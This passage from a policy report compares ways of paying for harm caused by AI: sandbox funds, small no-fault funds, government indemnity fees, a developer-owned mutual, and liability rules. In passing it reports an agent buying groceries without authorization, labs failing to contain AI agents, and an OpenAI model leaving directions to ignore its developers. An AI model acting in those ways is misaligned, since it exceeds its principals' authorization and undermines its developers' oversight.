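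More recent proposals differ in whom they cover and who pays. Ha-Chi Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, wants governments to compensate people harmed by AI products being tested in "regulatory sandboxes", where a regulator supervises the trial and waives some rules. Iskandar Haykel, who wrote ARI's report on the stick, the carrot and the net, suggests starting with small funds for particular kinds of loss. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would make developers buy government protection against disasters too large for insurers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer, which its customers would own.

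The government indemnity and the mutual insurer would insure developers against liability, so victims would get money only if a developer were liable. They are therefore not no-fault schemes, but they address the same problem of how to pay for AI harm without discouraging safety work. They would also change developers' incentives in ways that a fund would not.

| Proposal | Who could be compensated | Who pays | Can victims sue? | What developers disclose |
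|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox fund (Tran) | People harmed during supervised trials | Taxpayers | Undecided | Whatever the sandbox's rules require |
| The "net" (ARI) | People with losses of a listed kind | Probably the industry | In some cases | Incidents, if the government sets up a reporting program |
| Government indemnity (Trout) | Victims of disasters for which a developer is liable | Developers, through a fee on each training run | Yes | Estimates of risk, in a survey |
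| Mutual insurer (Trout and colleagues) | Victims of harm for which a member is liable | Member companies | Yes | Incidents, to fellow members |

### Public money for supervised trials

Companies in a sandbox usually remain liable for harm to outsiders, but the waived rules can make negligence harder to prove. Suppose the agent in Ruth's case was being tested in a sandbox, and the regulator had waived a rule requiring a person to confirm every cancellation. Ruth's lawyers could normally use a breach of that rule as evidence of negligence, but now the developer can reply that it did what the regulator allowed. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises such a test shares responsibility for the harm and should help pay for it.

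Tran models the fund on the vaccine injury programs, but the comparison is imperfect. American vaccine makers pay a flat tax on each dose, whereas companies would contribute nothing under her scheme. Congress also acted after two of the three makers of a vaccine had left the market. Tran acknowledges that liability rules have not yet demonstrably held back AI, but argues that governments should act before they do.

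Tran expects companies to be more open about risks and incidents if they don't fear punishing lawsuits. But in *Who Foots the Bill?* the fund operates alongside strict liability, so a company that reported an incident could still be sued and would have little new reason to be candid. Her companion paper leaves open whether the fund should supplement lawsuits or replace them, and whether governments could afford it (Tran). Replacing lawsuits would also remove one reason for companies to prevent harm.

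Denmark's experience suggests that replacing lawsuits with no-fault compensation would not produce many reports unless the law also required reporting and protected staff. A sandbox regulator could impose a similar duty to report as a condition of entry. It could also require particular tests, as the FDA does before it licenses a vaccine, so testing need not decline even if companies paid nothing for harm. But governments want to attract AI companies, and Tran warns of "sandbox shopping", in which companies choose the country with the loosest rules.

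She also expects regulators and developers to learn from the claims which products and trial conditions were dangerous. New Zealand had the same opportunity but took 43 years to publish detailed figures for its public hospitals. A legislature that wants failure data to reach other developers would have to require publication and specify how much detail companies must allow.

Tran has since become more cautious about public money. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), she warns that state-backed funds could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and could start a race to weaken regulation. She notes that few scholars favor full state funding except where the government takes part in the risky activity, as it does in a sandbox. Her proposal is therefore a poor guide for AI products on the open market, where most harm is likely to happen.

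### Small funds that leave room for lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account but had never authorized a purchase. If he had sued, OpenAI could have argued that he was partly to blame. ARI points out that in four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault can recover nothing. A no-fault fund could compensate claimants without deciding whether they were at fault.

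Haykel suggests a pilot fund for financial agents that would cover unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. Fowler's eggs probably cost too little to qualify. The pilot is sensible because a bank record shows the size of the loss and often how it happened. It would give administrators some experience before they handled cases like Ruth's, but that experience might not help much because a bank error is much easier to prove than a medical injury.

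A hybrid scheme would keep some liability. In states with no-fault car insurance, people with minor injuries claim from insurance, while those with severe injuries can still sue. Under a similar rule for AI, someone who lost an eye could sue the developer, but someone who only had to rebook an appointment could not.

The hybrid would probably increase the number of small incidents that outsiders hear about, as workers' compensation did for accidents at work. Small AI failures can be useful warnings, since the fault that let an agent buy eggs without permission might also let it empty an account. But developers would still hesitate to report them, because if an agent later caused a severe injury, the earlier report would help the victim show that the developer knew of the danger. The hybrid therefore needs a protection for reporting, but victims should still be able to use the underlying logs.

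Another hybrid resembles the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay victims when the company responsible can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from that company. Haykel argues that recovering the money preserves deterrence. Trout (2025) cites the fund in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as an example of the worst kind of moral hazard, because most of its income comes from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

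The effect of an AI compensation fund on developers' incentives depends on how often the fund recovers its payments from them. A fund that compensated victims and then pursued the developer would have more money and expertise than an individual victim, and could bring one case for many victims. The developer would have a stronger reason to test than under an ordinary flat levy, but as much reason to hide the incident as it would without the fund. The main benefit would be a greater chance that someone traced the harm to its source.

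Haykel himself worries that the safest companies may leave a voluntary scheme because they don't want to subsidize the others, which would raise contributions for those that remain. Compulsory membership would prevent this. He also expects companies to invest too little in safety if a collective fund pays for their mistakes, and he sees no reliable data for calculating contributions. He suggests a federal incident-reporting program to supply the data. However, developers will be slow to provide data that could raise their own contributions, so the program would have to be compulsory or keep companies' names from whoever sets the contributions.

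The government could also begin with estimates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. Insurers would at least have to state their assumptions. An administrator could not use the estimates to decide how to charge two developers differently, because that depends on the developers' own safety work.

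### Fees based on developers' private estimates

Under Trout's proposed government indemnity, every company that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely they are.

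Developers know the most about their models but want low fees, so Trout uses a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether models of a certain size have more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. On average they predict that 20 will say yes, but 30 do. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

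- "Yes" scores log(30/20), or about 0.41.
- "No" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen alarming test results will expect more people to say "yes" than the average respondent does. The engineer will therefore think "yes" is likely to be surprisingly common, so the honest answer also has the best expected score. This works only if respondents expect most others to answer honestly. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and would fine developers that colluded.

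A developer might still lie if a lower fee was worth more than a good score. Trout suggests that the government could either pay much more for good scores or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. Under the second remedy, developers could all save money by agreeing to understate the risk, but each could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. Developers may therefore exaggerate the dangers of their competitors' models instead of understating the dangers of their own.

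The second remedy also removes a reason for developers to avoid testing. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, companies may avoid investigating their own risks if bad results would raise their premiums. If the government ignores a developer's own survey answers, a worrying test result can't raise the developer's fee as long as the result stays private. But this gives the developer a new reason not to publish, because the other experts would read about the result and give higher estimates in the next survey.

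The fee is less certain to reward safety work. Trout criticizes the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear power because they depended only on a plant's maximum output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more carefully. His own sample survey question covers any AI trained with a given amount of computation. Unless the survey also covered particular developers or safeguards, a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The fee would then discourage large training runs but otherwise work much like a flat levy.

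Trout considers it an advantage that developers can reveal how worried they are without revealing security-sensitive details. But this is a drawback for sharing failure data. If every developer's estimate doubled in a year, the government would know that something had gone wrong without knowing what to fix.

The fees would also help by paying for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which favors projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $4 million if one developer gave $4 million, but (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, if four developers gave $1 million each. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate on tools they all needed, such as better monitors for agents.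 Trout acknowledges that they would also have a reason to disguise one contribution as several.

### An insurer that AI companies own

American mutual insurance dates from 1752, when Benjamin Franklin helped found a company to insure houses in Philadelphia against fire. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says the company encouraged building in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. The owners of a mutual pay for one another's losses, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful.

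In September 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a mutual for frontier AI companies that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, and that most suits end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which co-authors Kvist and Dattani co-founded. AIUC would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

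Trout's 2025 article, which AIUC did not finance, explains how a government could lead developers to form such a mutual. The government would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, and would forbid insurers to exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical and biological attacks. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $300 million of coverage would cost $18–30 million a year. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for coverage much above $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual or wait for the government to make insurers act together.

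These proposals are modelled on nuclear power. If a major accident exhausts the private insurance, all American reactor operators must contribute to compensation. Aashish Reddy's newsletter explains that this gave every operator a stake in its competitors' safety, which is partly why the industry set up its own safety body. The industry's main liability insurer employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and help set its premium. These inspections are better evidence for regular testing than the experience of Ontario's employers, whose premiums depended on claims they could suppress.

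A mutual would probably also learn of more incidents than a court does. Insurers can refuse to pay customers who break their policy terms, so a developer that hid an incident could lose its coverage. That loss would be part of F, the penalty for silence in the earlier formula. It would matter most to a company facing a claim it couldn't afford, the situation in which ordinary liability is weakest.

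The public might not hear about the same incidents. Under a negligence rule, courts judge a company partly by what the rest of its industry does. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could therefore save money by keeping industry standards low, and might avoid safety research that would raise them. For the same reason, members might agree not to publish an incident review that helped victims sue. Cyber insurers already prefer to suppress forensic findings that could become evidence. Trout thinks strict liability would work better, because a low industry standard would no longer protect anyone. Members would still have a reason to keep victims from tracing harm to them.

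Members of the mutual should share more information with each other about dangerous model behavior. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks, according to LawAI (2026). Engineers who could compare the four cases in detail might find common faults that no single organization would notice. But the members would also be competitors, and Ding's model suggests that a laboratory will hesitate to describe a dangerous capability if doing so reveals how far ahead it is. Trout proposes that companies lend engineers to the mutual, which would improve its expertise but make leaks more likely. A permanent staff with no ties to the members would reduce that risk.

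Trout would also bar developers from using captives, which are insurance companies that cover only their parent company. He argues that a captive would do little to correct a developer's overconfidence or its haste to beat competitors. The University of Michigan's hospitals are a partial counterexample, since they insured their doctors through their own company and still became more open about mistakes. However, their losses were small enough to pay, and the university kept the savings from settling early. A captive could not cover a disaster that cost more than its parent was worth.

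In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, partly so that they monitor one another. This would give a developer a reason to warn a competitor before a disaster. But after a disaster, every company would save money if nobody could prove which industry's product was responsible, so governments could not rely on competitors to expose the cause.

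### Immunity in return for audits or disclosure

Some legislators have tried to encourage openness by limiting AI developers' liability. California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would let the attorney general license private organizations to audit AI developers. A developer that passed an audit would gain a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. In exchange, developers would have to publish and update information about training data, known failures and safeguards. The protection would not cover reckless or fraudulent conduct.

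The RISE Act would not affect Ruth's claim, because the man who used the agent was not acting as a licensed professional. Under SB 813, however, a certified developer could use its certificate to defend against her claim, although she had no part in choosing the product. ARI suggests limiting immunity to claims by the users and businesses that chose a certified agent, which would leave bystanders like Ruth free to sue.

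The RISE Act is closer to the vaccine law, because its protection depends on what the company discloses. It should encourage developers to publish failures they already know about, but it would do less to make them look for new ones, since a developer that had tested very little could truthfully report only a few failures. The vaccine law has the same weakness, but the FDA can order more tests.

SB 813 would make developers test whatever the auditors required, but auditors could compete for customers by demanding less. The attorney general could withdraw an auditor's license, but Haykel doubts that the office would have the technical knowledge to recognize a bad audit. He adds that an audit can become outdated within weeks or months. Early American mining insurers gave discounts for safety measures, and deaths rose anyway. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth far more than a discount,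 so companies would have more reason to satisfy the auditor without making their products safer.

The idea continues to attract support. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, July 2026), the law scholar Gabriel Weil responds to a growing number of scholars and policymakers who want competing private bodies to certify AI developers. He objects that these bodies would have no money of their own at stake.

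### The case for keeping liability

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Car insurers pay for the crashes their customers cause, so they finance an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want its ratings to be accurate. An AI insurer would similarly lose money if it relied on a safety assessment that understated the risk. Weil also argues that customers put too little pressure on companies to invest in safety. This is especially true when the victims are bystanders like Ruth.

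Insurance can't create this incentive for a disaster that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. For such risks, Weil has proposed letting courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that shows it also risked a much larger one. For example, if an agent caused limited damage to a power grid, its developer might have to pay extra because the same fault could have caused a national blackout.

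Trout replies that Weil's rule would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Juries would have to guess the size of a risk that never materialized, and a company might spend its money on better lawyers. The rule could also make reporting a small harm cost a developer far more than the harm itself, and the most alarming near disasters would be the most expensive to report. It would need very good tracing of harms to avoid encouraging developers to conceal them.

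Ordinary liability has the advantage that it already applies, and the penalties in current disclosure laws are too small to replace it. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for the deadliest incidents. In the invented example, a developer that reported a $100 million harm could expect to lose $60 million in court. With a $1 million penalty for failing to report, reporting would be cheaper than silence only if outsiders had more than a 98% chance of tracing the harm anyway.

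Tran replies that strict liability would drive out small companies and leave the market to rich ones. This is a reasonable concern about small businesses that adapt other companies' models, but a weaker objection to bills that apply only to the largest developers. Trout and colleagues' complaint that settlements rarely include an explanation of what went wrong is stronger. But a government could give independent experts the power to investigate serious AI incidents without restricting lawsuits, as many countries do after plane crashes.

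Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to develop the market. Insurers that do sell coverage may be unable to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, an objection Schwarcz and Wolff have raised based on the history of cyber insurance. Trout answers that insurers can still charge more for larger operations and refuse customers that lack basic safeguards. That would discourage reckless growth, but a premium based mainly on a company's size gives the company little reason to look for unfamiliar hazards.

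### Where the comparison with other schemes fails

AI has no equivalent of the US vaccine program's injury table, which lets special masters presume the cause of a listed injury. Such a table would be hard to maintain because developers replace their models often, and the same model can behave differently when a customer gives it new tools. A table could list an agent's actions, such as making unauthorized payments or deleting records, instead of people's injuries. That would help Ruth prove that an agent had wronged her, but she would still have to prove that a seven-week delay caused her to lose an eye.

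Tran argues that a no-fault fund avoids the difficulty of proving what happened inside an opaque AI system. Such a fund removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove what caused the harm, and the evidence is often in the developer's logs. Many claims under the American compensation program for Covid-19 vaccines already fail because medical records are missing. Ruth couldn't supply the developer's logs even if she knew they existed.

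An AI fund would therefore need the power to demand those logs, as Denmark's patient compensation association can demand a clinic's records. Developers would also have to keep their logs long enough to cover injuries that appear slowly. If a developer had deleted its logs, the law could presume that its agent caused the harm. These rules would make harms easier to trace whether or not the legislature barred lawsuits, and they may be more valuable than the fund itself.

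A single flaw in an AI model can also harm many people at once. Suppose a fund expects 1,000 unrelated claims a year. The actual number will fall between about 900 and 1,100 in nearly every year, so the administrator can plan for it. Suppose instead that the claims come from a flaw that has a 10% chance of appearing each year and would injure 10,000 people. The average is the same, but the fund pays nothing in most years and then receives ten years' worth of claims at once. The vaccine program's eight special masters already have a backlog, even though their claims arrive at a far steadier rate.

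If one model causes ten thousand similar claims, the problem is much easier to notice than if it causes only one, provided that the fund records which model each claim involved. A single correction to the model might then prevent any more such claims.

The victims may also live in different countries. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice because of a flaw in the original model, a local fund could compensate the patient but might have no power to make the American developer pay or share its test results. During the pandemic, international organizations set up a cross-border no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries. Manufacturers cooperated because they wanted protection before supplying their vaccines. A developer that has already released its model has less reason to cooperate.

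Some losses would exceed any fund. The 1957 Price-Anderson Act dealt with this for nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private insurance and having the government cover losses above the insured amount. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with compulsory insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal support for extreme ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A promise of compensation would be worthless if the disaster destroyed the government. Trout's indemnity fee could still discourage a company from taking that risk, because the company would pay before training the model.

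Finally, a compensation fund would receive no claims for dangerous behavior that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the 27 summaries in which an OpenAI model left directions to ignore its developers. The fund would need a separate reporting system alongside it, as Denmark has, and that system would need the authority to ask for test results when nobody has been hurt.
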